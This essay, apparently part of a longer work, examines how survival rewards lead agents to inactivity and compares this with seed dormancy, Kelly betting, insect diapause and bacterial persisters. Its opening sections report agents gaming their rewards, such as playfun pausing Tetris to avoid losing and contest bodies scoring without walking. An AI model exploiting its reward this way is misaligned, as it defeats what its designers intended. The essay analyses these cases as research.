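When λ was low, so that predicted calm made up most of the reward, episodes became long sooner. But the car made only small movements and showed little progress on the task. With λ at zero this was probably the true optimum. The calm signal is a positive number at every step until a crash, so it works like an alive bonus that pays more in open space, and the car had nothing else to earn. A better learning algorithm would have found the same behaviour faster. (The car's controls were a set of steering angles, so it may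 not have been able to park.)

Middling values of λ did best, and McDuff and Kapoor single out 0.25, which still put three quarters of the weight on calm. They also tried changing the weight over time, with λ = 1 − 1/N in episode N, so calm had all the weight in the first episode, half in the second and 1% in the hundredth. In the speed experiment, this car's episodes lasted longer than those of the car with λ fixed at 0.25, which McDuff and Kapoor attribute to the car learning early on not to crash. They claim an advantage in episode length, not speed, so the result is evidence of safer learning but doesn't show whether the car also drove better.

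A contest at the 2019 NeurIPS machine learning conference had a similar weakness in its scoring. Entrants trained a simulated, muscle-driven human body to walk in the directions given by a map. The body earned an alive bonus and a reward for footsteps, and lost points for effort and for straying from the target velocity. In *Is this reward function good for competition evaluation?*, the entrant luckeciano warned the organisers that a body could collect nearly all of the reward without leaving its starting place. In a test, an agent that made one long footstep earned 47 points and lost only about 10. The entrant had first argued that standing at the start incurred no penalty because the target velocity there was zero, but then withdrew that claim as a mistake.

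Despite the warning about what might win, walking won the contest. AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2019* (2019), the contest's results page, lists a top score of 1,490 points, followed by 1,347 and 1,304. By then the organisers had added a further bonus for the task, so these scores are not directly comparable with the 37 points from the single footstep. They suggest that staying put was at most a local optimum under the final rules, but provide little evidence about the original rules.

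Tom Murphy's playfun, a program that plays old Nintendo games, paused Tetris. It has no explicit reward for survival. It first analyses a recording of a person playing to find places in the console's memory where the numbers tend to go up. It then searches for button presses that make those numbers go up again, comparing several dozen possible continuations at a time.

Playfun stacked Tetris pieces badly and never completed a line. Just before the piece that would have ended the game, it pressed pause and left the game paused. Pausing may well have been the best move available at that point, since a paused game can't be lost and the alternative was immediate defeat. But it was a poor result for the game as a whole, because a player that could complete lines would have kept scoring. Inactivity can therefore be optimal in a position that only bad play leads to.

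In Bubble Bobble, playfun used the pause button to wait. With its last life in danger, it paused for about 1,000 frames while it searched through random continuations. When it found a promising one, it resumed the game and killed three monsters. An observer who saw only the first 900 frames could not have distinguished this pause from the one in Tetris.

Murphy also saw the search fill up with plans to press no buttons. The console's memory contains frame counters and a marker for the position in the music, which go up whatever the player does. Playfun counted these increases as progress, so they worked as an accidental alive bonus. To fix this, Murphy limited how often the search could draw on any one sequence of button presses and kept some of the plans completely random.

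### Learning from recorded data

All the agents discussed so far learned by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour and can't test anything. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found that such agents have what they call a survival instinct, meaning a tendency to stay close to the recorded data. This tendency need not make an agent inactive.

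Li and colleagues ran one experiment on the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to move forward quickly without falling. They replaced the rewards in the training recordings with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. Agents trained on these wrong rewards still hopped forward, often better than the policies that had produced the recordings, and they stayed upright longer. In some cases they did better than agents trained on the true reward. The researchers found similar results with several other algorithms and on dozens of data sets.

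The explanation is pessimism, a standard precaution in offline learning. When an action is missing from the data, its outcome is unknown, so the algorithm assumes the worst. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm in effect maximises whatever reward the data contain, under the constraint that the agent almost never ends up in a situation outside the data. Meeting that constraint requires looking ahead, because even an action that is common in the data can lead to a situation the data don't cover.

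In one example, agents learn from recordings made in a small grid that contains a key, worth 1 point, and some lava, worth −1. A recording stops early if the agent touches lava. An agent that reaches the key can stay there forever, so the longest recordings end at the key. A pessimistic learner assumes that a recording that breaks off leads to the worst possible outcome, so it prefers the long ones. It goes to the key even when trained with any of three different wrong rewards, while an agent that only imitates the recordings fails.

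Li and colleagues remark that none of the wrong rewards encourages the hopper to stay alive. This is clearly true of the zero rewards, but less clear for the random rewards, which are never negative, so a longer run adds up to a higher total. The reversed rewards are the most striking case, because they penalise the behaviour that the agents showed.

The hopper stayed active because pessimism favours behaviour that the recordings cover well, and these recordings covered useful movement. The same argument implies that recordings of a robot standing still would produce an agent that stands still, whatever its reward. Li and colleagues warn that biased data can work against the designer's intentions even when the reward is correct. A pessimistic agent's level of activity depends mostly on its data, whereas a Humanoid trained by trial and error stands still because of its reward and because walking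 is hard to learn.

### How selective the record is

These cases became known because somebody noticed something odd, so they don't show how often survival objectives produce inactive agents. The Tetris result comes from a single game, and the contest warning comes from a single test. Mania and colleagues mention the standing robots to explain why they changed the reward, and the Pommerman papers mention the missing bombs to explain why the game is hard. Nobody has a similar reason to report the many runs in which an alive bonus helped a robot learn to walk. Of the cases here, only the comparison of bonuses on Walker2D both varied a survival reward with everything else held fixed and found a standing agent, and it covered one body and one algorithm.

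Some inactive agents may also have gone unnoticed. A score near 5,000 on Humanoid looks respectable in a table, and one of the success thresholds that Mania and colleagues criticise was half that. Anyone who reads only the scores could mistake a robot that only stands for one that has begun to walk.

A proper estimate would need many training runs under one fixed reward, with both distance travelled and survival time recorded. Restarting training from a policy that already walks would also help. If the agent keeps walking and outscores the agents that stand, standing was a local optimum. If its score rises as it gradually stops walking, the reward favours standing still.

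## Why some seeds wait: Cohen's model of dormancy

Annual plants grow, set seed and die within a year, but some of their seeds stay dormant in the soil even in good conditions. A seed that waits produces nothing that year and may rot before the next year. The biologist Dan Cohen explained in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment* (1966) how natural selection could still favour waiting. His model became the classic account of dormancy as bet-hedging, which means accepting lower average reproductive success in exchange for less variation between good and bad periods.

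Cohen's model is about how fast the number of seeds grows over many years, whereas a Humanoid that stands still does so because standing is safe for that one robot.

### The model

Each year a fraction G of the living seeds, called the germination fraction, sprouts, and the rest stay dormant. A dormant seed survives to the next year with probability s. A sprouted seed becomes a plant that dies at the end of the season, and its yield of new seeds depends on the weather. Cohen solved the model for any range of yields. Law and Xue (2023), in *Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment*, describe the simplest version, with only two kinds of year. A good year comes with probability p and gives Y new seeds per plant, and a bad year gives none.

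For each seed in the soil at the start of a year, the average number at the end is therefore

good year: GY + (1 − G)s

bad year: (1 − G)s

The seeds have no advance sign of which kind of year is coming, and G stays the same from year to year.

Suppose half of all years are good, a plant leaves 10 seeds in a good year, and 90% of dormant seeds survive each year. If every seed germinates, the population grows tenfold in a good year and disappears in the first bad one. If every seed stays dormant, the population shrinks by 10% a year. A rule that rewarded each seed for its own lifetime would favour full dormancy, which leads to extinction.

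### Why the ordinary average misleads

If every seed germinates, the number of seeds is multiplied by 10 in a good year and by 0 in a bad one, and the arithmetic mean of these factors is 5. The expected number of seeds after ten years is therefore 5^10, or nearly ten million for each seed at the start. But 1,023 of the 1,024 equally likely ten-year histories include a bad year and end with no seeds. The whole expectation comes from the one remaining history, which ends with ten billion seeds for each seed at the start.

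Lewontin and Cohen argued that if the geometric mean of the yearly factors is below 1, the population is almost certain to dwindle away in the long run, however high their arithmetic mean is. Okabe and Yoshimura (2022), in *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty*, find this more convincing than the common argument that the geometric mean governs growth because yearly factors multiply. They call the common argument wrong because arithmetic means also multiply when years are independent, as they did in the calculation above.

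Taking logarithms shows why, because it turns the product of the yearly factors into a sum, as it did with Yoshida's chances of survival. Over a long period, the average of the terms in that sum settles close to its expected value, just as the share of heads settles close to a half in a long series of coin tosses. Almost every long history therefore grows at about the same rate per year:

log growth rate = p log(GY + (1 − G)s) + (1 − p) log((1 − G)s)

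Undoing the logarithm gives the geometric-mean growth rate, which is the long-run multiplication factor per year.

Variation lowers the geometric mean. A population that multiplies by 1.5 in half of all years and by 0.5 in the other half has an arithmetic mean of 1, but one year of each kind leaves it with only 75% of its members. Its geometric mean is about 0.87. Okabe and Yoshimura give an approximation for fairly small fluctuations:

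geometric mean ≈ arithmetic mean × exp(−variance / (2 × arithmetic mean²))

For this population, the approximation gives 0.88. A genotype can therefore do better in the long run with a lower average success if its variance also falls enough.

### The best germination fraction

Raising G slightly increases the factor for a good year, because each extra seed that sprouts is replaced by Y new ones instead of a fraction s of itself. It also lowers the factor for a bad year. The growth rate is highest where the two effects on the logarithms cancel:

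p(Y − s)/(GY + (1 − G)s) = (1 − p)/(1 − G)

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in G gives

G = (pY − s)/(Y − s)

If pY is below s, a seed that sprouts leaves fewer seeds on average than a seed that waits. The formula then gives a negative number, and the best possible fraction is zero, which means full dormancy. The population still shrinks, because no new seeds replace those that die, but it shrinks more slowly than it would with any other fraction.

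In the example, G = (5 − 0.9)/(10 − 0.9), or about 0.45. The table compares this with other fractions.

| Germination fraction | Factor in a good year | Factor in a bad year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 3.18 | 0.68 | 1.93 | 1.46 |
| 0.45 | 5.00 | 0.50 | 2.75 | 1.57 |
| 0.75 | 7.73 | 0.23 | 3.98 | 1.32 |
| 0.90 | 9.09 | 0.09 | 4.59 | 0.90 |
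| 1 | 10.00 | 0 | 5.00 | 0 |

At the best germination fraction, the population grows by about 57% a year, although the arithmetic mean of its yearly growth factors is only a little more than half what it would be with full germination. Over ten years, five good and five bad in any order, it multiplies about 92 times. A population with 90% germination shrinks about as fast as one that never germinates.

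The growth rate changes little near the best germination fraction. A population with a fraction of 0.35 or 0.55 grows about 1.7% more slowly per year than one with the best fraction. After a century it would be less than a fifth as large, but a biologist would struggle to detect the difference in growth in a few seasons of fieldwork.

Law and Xue note that when the yield is very high, the formula reduces to G ≈ p, so the best germination fraction is close to the frequency of good years. If a good year gave 1,000 seeds per plant instead of 10, the best fraction in the example would rise only from 0.45 to 0.50. However large the yield, some seeds should stay dormant if half of all years kill every plant.

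### The same rule for betting

Gamblers and investors face the same problem when they decide how much of their money to risk. Suppose a gambler repeatedly stakes a fraction f of her wealth on a bet that returns Y times the stake with probability p and nothing otherwise. Her wealth is multiplied by fY + (1 − f) when she wins and by 1 − f when she loses. These are the seeds' yearly factors with s = 1, because money she does not bet keeps its full value. The fraction that makes her wealth grow fastest is therefore

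f = (pY − 1)/(Y − 1)

This is the Kelly rule, which John Kelly derived in 1956. Okabe and Yoshimura give the example of a bet that has a 60% chance of doubling the stake and otherwise loses it. The formula gives (1.2 − 1)/(2 − 1), so the gambler should bet 20% of her wealth each time. Her wealth then grows by about 2% per bet in the long run. If she staked everything each time, her expected wealth would be higher, but she would be broke after her first loss.

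The equivalence also holds when dormant seeds can die. Dividing both yearly factors by s gives the factors for a bet that returns Y/s times the stake, and the Kelly rule for that bet is Cohen's formula. In the example, a yield of 10 seeds with 90% survival in the soil corresponds to a bet that returns about 11 times the stake.

The Kelly rule maximises growth, which is not the same as avoiding ruin. Using a measure based on the long-run probability of bankruptcy, Okabe and Yoshimura find that the same gambler should not bet at all.

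### When dormancy does not pay

Dormancy helps only if bad years are very bad. Suppose a plant leaves a few seeds even in a bad year, and every seed currently germinates. Holding back one seed in a hundred reduces the population's yield by 1% but adds s/100 surviving seeds for each seed the population started with. In a year with yield Y, these survivors add s/Y per cent to the population at the end of the year. Holding back a few seeds therefore raises the long-run growth rate only if the average of s/Y over all years is greater than 1.

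In the example, the average is greater than 1 only if a plant leaves fewer than about 0.47 seeds in a bad year. At 0.5 seeds per plant, the population loses half its seeds in each bad year, but the best strategy is still for every seed to germinate. So ordinary fluctuations in harvest are not enough to favour dormancy in this model.

Dormancy has no advantage if every year is good, since p = 1 gives G = 1. Blath, Hermann and Slowik (2020), in *A branching process model for dormancy and seed banks*, prove a similar result for small populations, in which chance births and deaths matter. In their simplest model, each active cell either divides or dies, and a competing type sometimes goes dormant instead of dividing. If conditions are constant and the cells without dormancy can grow, the type with dormancy always has a lower chance of surviving indefinitely. If conditions are too poor for growth,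 both types are certain to die out, but dormancy can delay extinction.

Blath and colleagues also mention that dormancy can be beneficial even in a stable environment if competition for resources is strong enough. Dormancy by itself is therefore not evidence of bet-hedging.

Gianella, Bradford and Guzzon (2021), in *Ecological, (epi)genetic and physiological aspects of bet-hedging in angiosperms*, report that hundreds of flowering plant species hedge their bets, but that domestication selected against this in crops, in favour of rapid and uniform germination. Because farmers store seed, crops don't need the reserve of dormant seed that wild plants leave in the soil.

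### Playing safe and spreading the risk

Dormancy in only some of a plant's seeds is an example of diversified bet-hedging, in which one genotype produces offspring that behave differently. In conservative bet-hedging, all the offspring adopt the same low-risk behaviour. *Optimal germination timing in unpredictable environments* (ten Brink, Gremer and Kokko, 2020) illustrates the difference with the timing of germination within one growing season. A plant whose seeds all sprout late is conservative, because it gives up some growing time to avoid frost or drought early in the season. A plant whose seeds sprout on many dates is diversified.

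Conservative bet-hedging can do better than dormancy if a safe enough option exists. Suppose a hardier variant of the example plant leaves two seeds every year, good or bad. Its arithmetic mean is 2, against 5 for the original plant with full germination. But its population doubles every year, which beats the original plant's growth factor of 1.57 with the best germination fraction. The hardier variant needs no dormant seeds and is active every year.

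Dormancy can also favor a riskier strategy among the active seeds. In a model by ten Brink and colleagues, seeds that sprout early produce three times as many offspring as late ones if the season starts well, but die if it starts badly. Without dormancy, a genotype whose active seeds all sprout early dies out in the first year with a bad start, but enough dormant seeds in the soil can allow it to survive such years. The best share of early sprouters among the active seeds therefore rises with the share of dormant seeds. The researchers also find that when bad years are common, the best strategy combines a large dormant share with early germination by the rest.

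### Why a single seed cannot diversify

The fraction 0.45 describes all the seeds of a genotype together, since each seed either sprouts or does not. A single seed that sprouts with probability 0.45 has about a 49% chance of surviving a bad year, because it must both stay dormant and not die in the soil. A seed that always stays dormant has a 90% chance. The seed that sprouts at random also has fewer expected offspring than one that always sprouts. Sprouting at random gives a seed an average of the two outcomes, which can't be better than the better of the two.

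If ten seeds have the same genotype and each sprouts or stays dormant independently, the chance that a bad year kills all ten is only about 0.1%. In nearly every year some seeds survive in the soil, and in nearly every good year others sprout. The genotype therefore gets a mixture of outcomes each year, whereas a single seed gets only one.

Natural selection can favour this mixture because copies of a gene in different seeds count equally towards its spread. In the example, a dormant seed leaves 0.9 seeds on average and a sprouting seed leaves 5. A variant that always sprouted would spread faster in good years, but the first bad year would wipe it out. In *Is Bacterial Persistence a Social Trait?*, Gardner, West and Griffin (2007) add that dormant cells also benefit active ones by leaving them more resources. Their model predicts that selection for dormancy is stronger when the cells are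 closely related, as in a single clone, and when resources are scarce.

The benefit of diversification also depends on the seeds facing the same danger at the same time. If each sprouting seed had an independent 50% chance of success, about half of a large population would succeed every year. Full germination would then multiply the population by about 5 every year, and holding seeds back would only slow its growth. A drought, however, kills all the seedlings at once. Gianella and colleagues therefore describe bet-hedging as a trade-off among the mean of reproductive success, its variance, and its correlation between individuals.

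A gambler can diversify alone by dividing her money, and an agent could do the same with a divisible reserve. But an agent with one body can't leave part of it in a shelter. A simulated robot that stands still in some runs and walks in others doesn't hedge either, because its training averages the scores of separate runs instead of multiplying them.

### Desert annuals

The longest-running evidence about seeds comes from Tumamoc Hill in Arizona's Sonoran Desert, where Lawrence Venable and colleagues followed annual plants. Desert Laboratory's *Bet Hedging with Seed Banks* summarises 21 years of their data. Reproduction varied with each year's rainfall, more in some species than in others. The species whose reproduction varied most had the lowest germination fractions, as bet-hedging theory predicts.

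That comparison alone can't show that variation in rainfall caused the difference, because the species also differ in how well their dormant seeds survive. Cuello, Gremer and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals*, tested a more complete model on ten species with 30 years of data. They built on earlier work by Gremer and Venable, which added competition between seedlings to the seed-bank calculation.

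For each species, Cuello and colleagues estimated how a plant's chance of reproducing depended on rainfall, and then how many seeds the successful plants produced. A seedling's yield falls as more seedlings grow around it, so the best germination fraction depends on what the other plants do. They therefore looked for a fraction such that no rare variant with a different fraction could multiply faster than the plants using it.

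These predictions explained 69% of the variation in the germination fractions observed in the field (after a transformation that spreads out values near 0 and 1). Seed survival was the most important factor. It ranged from about 27% a year in one species to 83% in another, and species whose seeds survived better kept more of them dormant. This matches the direction predicted by Cohen's formula, in which a higher s lowers G. Species that reproduced better in dry years had higher germination fractions, which fits the result that dormancy only helps if bad years are very bad.

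However, the plants usually kept more seeds dormant than the model predicted. The model may leave out some danger to growing plants, or some benefit of waiting. The comparison also covered only ten species, so other differences between them may have affected the result, and nobody changed the climate to see whether germination evolved in response.

Although seeds respond to their surroundings, some stay dormant even in conditions that make others sprout, as diversified bet-hedging requires. To test whether dormant seeds were only waiting for the right signal, researchers exposed seeds of eight Sonoran species to many combinations of summer heat, rainfall, germination temperature and day length. Many viable seeds did not germinate under any combination, and usually fewer than half did.

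### Insects that wait an extra winter

Many insects spend one winter in diapause, and some stay in it longer. *A multi‐year dormancy strategy in a cabbage beetle population in southeastern China* cites a count of 150 insect species with prolonged diapause, which usually lasts two to four years. It adds that researchers have followed only a few of these species for several years.

The chestnut weevil is one of the better-studied cases. Its larvae feed inside chestnuts, burrow into the ground in autumn and later emerge as adults. According to *Temporal Population Genetics of Time Travelling Insects*, 61% emerge after one winter, 35% after two and 4% after three. One unpredictable danger is a dry summer, which makes it hard for adults to dig their way out.

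In a field experiment near Lyon, biologists weighed larvae as they left the chestnuts, and 1,432 of them burrowed into mesh boxes of soil. A year later, 519 were alive, of which 275 had emerged as adults and 244 remained in diapause. Larvae that were heavier or had left the chestnuts later were more likely to remain in diapause. A larva's weight depends on its food and the temperature while it was growing, which are poor predictors of the next summer's weather. The extra winter therefore looks like a hedge rather than a response to a forecast.

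The experiment didn't show whether each genotype produces both kinds of larvae. A population could instead contain some genotypes that always emerge after one winter and others that always wait. Simulations based on 25 years of field data favour the bet-hedging explanation, but breeding experiments would test it more directly.

The weevil also doesn't follow Cohen's rule of a constant fraction. If the same fraction emerged every year and mortality were constant, each year's emergence would be a fixed proportion of the previous year's. The weevil's second group is 57% as large as its first, but its third is 11% as large as its second. A seed-eating wasp studied in *Temporal Population Genetics of Time Travelling Insects* departs further from the rule, with emergence peaking in the second and fourth years. A changing fraction is still compatible with bet-hedging, because Law and Xue show that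 when bad years come in runs, a seed population grows faster if the chance of germinating depends on a seed's age.

Evidence on the timing of diapause within a single year is less favourable to bet-hedging. Peer Community in Ecology's *When to diapause or not to diapause?* discusses an analysis that compared published data on the day length that triggers diapause in many insects with local climate records. If insects hedge against uncertain winters, their timing should vary more, or be more cautious, where the climate is less predictable. The analysis found only weak correlations between unpredictability and variation in timing, and none between unpredictability and departures from the best date. These findings count against bet-hedging in when insects enter diapause, but the analysis didn't test whether some individuals hedge by staying dormant for an extra year.

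### Bacterial persisters

An antibiotic often kills most of a bacterial population but leaves a few survivors, called persisters, that grow slowly or not at all during treatment. The cells that regrow from them are as sensitive to the antibiotic as before, so persisters are not resistant mutants. In *Bacterial persistence as a phenotypic switch*, Balaban, Merrin and colleagues used tiny channels to watch individual cells of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. They linked survival to differences that existed between genetically identical cells before exposure to the antibiotic. Normally growing cells switched into the slow-growing state and back.

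These experiments show the mechanism of diversified bet-hedging more directly than the plant evidence does, because the researchers could see one genotype producing both kinds of cell. However, Relias Media's *Persisters*, a commentary on the experiments, notes that the researchers used mutants with an unusually high proportion of persisters. The mutants made a rare event easier to observe, but we can't tell from their switching rates how much ordinary bacteria rely on dormancy.

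Some persisters may also form in response to the drug. The same commentary describes experiments in which ampicillin induced persistence by activating a cell's response to DNA damage. Johnson and Levin (2013), in *Pharmacodynamics, Population Dynamics, and the Evolution of Persistence in Staphylococcus aureus*, cite evidence that another antibiotic, ciprofloxacin, can help generate persisters. Bacteria can therefore become dormant at random (spontaneous switching) or in response to a signal (responsive switching). Only spontaneous switching protects a population against a drug that kills before the cells can react.

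In 2005, Edo Kussell and Stanislas Leibler calculated how often cells should switch at random. If the environment changes slowly, a population grows fastest when its cells switch at rates that match how often the environment changes. This result extends Cohen's finding that, when yields are high, the fraction of seeds that germinate should match the frequency of good years. But it describes an ideal population, and is not evidence that evolution has tuned the switching rates of real bacteria.

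The rival explanation is that persisters are accidents. As *Evolution of Bacterial Persistence to Antibiotics during a 50,000-Generation Experiment* (Mathé-Hubert, Amia and colleagues, 2022) describes it, a minimum rate of cellular errors is unavoidable, and these errors lock some cells in a state of low activity. Such errors would save a population from an antibiotic just as well as a hedge would, even if selection had never favoured them. Balaban and colleagues' observations fit both explanations because they show how dormant cells survive but not why the switch evolved.

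## Living longest and growing fastest as different targets of selection

Cohen's model measures the growth of a seed population, which is only one of at least four possible targets of selection:

- An individual's lifetime is the average time until one particular seed, or the plant it grows into, dies.
- Lineage survival is the chance that the seed or any of its descendants is alive on a given date.
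- Long-run growth is the geometric-mean growth rate, the factor by which a population multiplies per year over a long period.
- The expected number of offspring is the average number of descendants on a given date, counting the original seed if it is still alive.

The table applies the four targets to the example plant in Cohen's model (half of all years good, ten seeds in a good year, 90% survival in the soil). The lineage starts from one seed, and any target that needs a date uses one ten years ahead.

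| Germination fraction | Average lifetime | Chance that the lineage survives ten years | Long-run growth factor | Expected descendants after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 years | 35% | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.45 | 2 years | 39% | 1.57 | about 24,500 |
| 1 | 1 year | 0.1% | 0 | about 9.8 million |

Full dormancy gives the longest life, partial dormancy the fastest growth, and full germination the most expected offspring.

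A seed that never germinates has a 10% chance of dying each year, so it lives for ten years on average (counting the year in which it dies). An annual that sprouts at once lives for one year. But the dormant seed produces no offspring. Out of 100 such seeds, about 35 are alive after ten years. The chance that at least one is alive is about 40% after 50 years and 0.3% after 100 years.

The best strategy for lineage survival depends on the length of time considered. Over five years, a seed that never germinates has a 59% chance of survival, compared with 44% for a lineage with partial dormancy. By the tenth year, the partially dormant lineage is more likely to have survived. The dormant seed's chance of survival falls by a tenth every year. The lineage that sometimes germinates takes a large risk at the start, when it consists of one seed, but after a good year or two it has enough seeds that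 it is unlikely to die out.

### Why a seed has a reason to sprout

The whole advantage of sprouting comes from reproduction, which only an active plant can do.

If the plants were sterile, every year in Cohen's model would be a bad year, and only dormant seeds would survive. Full dormancy would then be best for all four targets.

A pure survival objective resembles the sterile case because an agent earns the same reward for a step whether it acts or waits, and acting never produces a second agent. The biology of seeds therefore predicts permanent inactivity if the agent has a safe place to stay and nothing runs out. It doesn't predict that the agent will divide its time between activity and rest, as a population of seeds divides its members. A reserve that needs refilling, like the robot's solar battery, gives the agent a reason to act, but only as often as survival requires.

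At the germination fraction that gives the fastest growth, a seed in the example lives only a fifth as long as it could. Seed dormancy therefore does not show that natural selection favours long individual lives.

### Growing faster without surviving longer

Biologists often use geometric-mean fitness to predict which population will survive in the long run. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, tested this with simulations that count only whole individuals. In a model that allows fractions, a shrinking population can fall to a hundredth of an individual and never die out.

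Each simulated population started with 100 individuals. In every generation, the computer picked one of two kinds of year at random, which set the average number of offspring. It then drew a number of offspring for each individual separately. A population went extinct when none of its individuals had offspring.

One case compared specialists with a bet-hedger when both kinds of year were equally common. The more successful specialist had a growth factor of 1.0 in one kind of year and 0.6 in the other, while the bet-hedger had factors of 0.80 and 0.79. The specialist had a slightly higher arithmetic mean (0.80 against 0.795) but a lower geometric mean (about 0.775 against 0.795). The bet-hedger was more likely to have survived up to about generation 30, as its geometric mean would suggest, but the specialist was more likely to have survived after about generation 40.

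Variation can help a population that is heading for extinction. The bet-hedger shrinks by about a fifth in every generation, whatever the weather. The specialist holds steady on average in its good years, so a long run of them can keep it alive past a distant date. Ross's gambler gains from a bold bet for a similar reason.

The reversal was tiny, and Okabe and colleagues needed a million runs to see it clearly. By generation 40, the expected size of either population was about a hundredth of an individual, so at most about 1% of runs can still have had survivors. The effect was clearer in a simpler comparison of three populations with the same geometric mean of 0.775. The growth factors were 0.8 and 0.75 in the first population, 1.0 and 0.6 in the second, and 1.2 and 0.5 in the third. After generation 15, the third population, whose growth varied most, was the most likely to survive.

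Survival also depends on how evenly offspring are spread among parents. Five parents with six offspring between them have a growth factor of 1.2 whether one parent has two and the others have one each, or one parent has all six. In the second case, four of the five family lines end immediately. Uneven reproduction like this can cause a small population to die out even if its average growth factor is above 1.

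Another simulation tested bet-hedging. Parents could place their offspring in a steady habitat with a growth factor of 0.98, or in a richer one with a factor of 1.2 in two thirds of years and 0.7 in the rest. Populations that used both habitats survived best, but the ideal split depended on the date at which survival was measured, so claims about long-term survival need to specify that date. Okabe and colleagues still consider the geometric mean a useful guideline. The reversal they found involves populations that were all certain to disappear, so it doesn't refute the case for dormancy in desert annuals, whose numbers can recover.

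### Persistence without reproduction

Some biologists and philosophers argue that selection can favour lasting longer even among things that never reproduce. Toman and Flegr (2017), in *Stability-based sorting*, distinguish two kinds of stability. An object has static stability if it lasts a long time without breaking down or turning into something else. Sorting by static stability leaves quartz on a beach or sturdy snowflakes on the ground. Things that copy themselves can also have dynamic stability, which depends on how much faster copies appear than disappear. An organism that puts few resources into its own upkeep and many into reproduction can therefore be short-lived but dynamically stable.

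The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard proposed defining fitness as the persistence of a lineage through time. This definition suits organisms such as quaking aspens. A single aspen grove can spread from its roots for thousands of years, and it is hard to say whether a new trunk is an offspring or part of the same tree.

*Darwinizing Gaia* (Doolittle, 2025) proposes adding persistence to the standard conditions for natural selection, which are variation, differences in survival and reproduction, and inheritance. An entity's resemblance to its earlier self would then count as a form of inheritance. Doolittle applies the idea to clones. A clone is a cell together with all its descendants, and as a whole it lasts or dies out but doesn't reproduce.

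Doolittle describes a thought experiment in which a mutation makes the bacteria in one clone vary in the temperature at which they grow best. At a constant temperature, the mutation is a handicap because some of the cells grow badly. If the temperature fluctuates, however, the varied clone may outlast a uniform one. The mutation can therefore help the clone survive even though it harms the average cell, much as dormancy helps a seed's lineage through a drought even though it lowers the seed's expected offspring.

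Microbes deep in the seabed may be the closest example in nature of selection for staying alive. In *Survival of the fewest*, Bradley, Amend and LaRowe (2018) modelled the sediment under the South Pacific Gyre, where there is so little life near the surface that hardly any food reaches the bottom. Some layers have been cut off for up to 75 million years, yet each cubic centimetre still contains thousands of cells. According to *Bioenergetic Controls on Microbial Ecophysiology in Marine Sediments*, cells in such nutrient-poor sediments use energy 10,000 to a million times more slowly than well-fed laboratory microbes.

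In the model, cells could be active or in one of three depths of dormancy, and only active cells could divide. The model matched the measured amounts of cells and carbon with very little growth. The cells spent nearly all their energy on maintenance, which used carbon equal to about 2% of their carbon mass each year. At that rate, a cell living off its own body would use up half of it in about 35 years. Bradley and colleagues therefore concluded that the microbes must feed on the sediment, and that fitness there depends on staying alive rather than growing.

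This conclusion comes from a model that fits the data, since nobody can watch cells for millions of years. The microbes also descend from cells that grew and divided, so their ability to survive didn't evolve entirely in the seabed. If conditions never improve, a cell that only maintains itself leaves no descendants, like a seed that never germinates.

A long dormancy can still end in growth. *Resurrection of a diatom after 7000 years from anoxic Baltic Sea sediment* reports that a single-celled alga recovered fully after about 6,900 years in the mud. The alga had kept its ability to respond to good conditions, which researchers provided.

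### Can persistence build adaptations?

Critics object that persistence alone can't produce anything complicated, because it lacks cumulative selection. Each new object has to acquire all its useful features at once, like someone trying to guess a phrase who has to guess every letter again on each attempt.

Toman and Flegr largely accept the objection. They say that sorting by static stability is slower than natural selection and can normally build only traits that take one or two changes, so it could hardly have produced an eye. *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis* adds that without copying and new mutations, the variety in a population can only shrink.

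One reply is that persistence can preserve traits that arose for other reasons. Toman and Flegr suggest that sexual reproduction began as a way to repair damaged DNA. It puts individuals at a disadvantage, but it later helped whole species adapt to changing conditions, and many species that gave it up died out. On this account, sexual reproduction arose through natural selection and became common because species that kept it tended to last longer.

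Another reply is that things can change while they persist. Arthur and Wilkinson (2026), in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, call selection by survival almost a tautology, since whatever survives must have had properties that allowed it to survive. They think it gains real explanatory power if the survivors also change. Thomas and colleagues similarly require a continuing supply of new variants, which need not come from copying. An ecological community, for example, can produce a new variant by breaking up and reassembling with different members. *From episodes to populations* describes a model in which patterns form and decay at different rates, and the longer-lived ones influence which patterns appear next. The model kept producing new patterns for thousands of generations without explicit copying or a fitness score.

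In 2006, the philosopher Samir Okasha dismissed selection without reproduction as unable to generate interesting adaptations. Hermida and Okasha (2025), in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, are more sympathetic to the idea, accepting that differences in persistence can count as natural selection in a population whose members vary. Such selection can explain why a trait became common, but not how it first arose. They reject the idea for a single entity because nobody could tell whether it lasted thanks to its traits or by luck, just as one toss that lands heads doesn't show whether a coin is biased. One long-lived AI agent is equally weak evidence that its strategy was good.

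The objection is weaker for inactivity than for most other traits. Standing still or switching off can be very simple, so a process that only filters existing candidates may well retain some inert ones. Organised dormancy is harder to obtain. A seed needs a tough coat, a store of food and some way to start growing again, and this combination is much more likely to come from repeated copying and selection than from filtering alone. Persistence alone should therefore leave many more things that never do anything than dormant things that can become active again.

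### Rewarding, copying and keeping agents

Ordinary reinforcement learning with an alive bonus targets an individual's lifetime. The algorithm averages the lengths of separate episodes, and a robot that stands until the episode's time limit earns the maximum bonus. None of its actions produce descendants within the episode.

Evolutionary search produces descendants, but what it selects for depends on how it tests candidates. Suppose a bold policy gets ten copies in an easy environment and none in a hard one, while a cautious policy gets three in both. If the search tests every policy in equal numbers of easy and hard environments and averages the results before copying, the bold policy wins with five copies, and the search selects for the expected number of offspring. If all the policies in a generation face the same environment, the first hard generation eliminates the bold policy. Growth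 then compounds across generations, as it does for seeds, so the search selects for long-run growth.

A seed must grow into a plant to reproduce, but a learning agent can be copied without being active. In Stanley and Miikkulainen's pole-balancing experiment, the search program did all the copying and chose the networks that lasted longest. In an environment with a safe resting place, the same program would copy an inactive network just as readily. To give agents a seed's incentive to become active, a designer would have to make copying depend on something only active agents can do, such as gathering resources.

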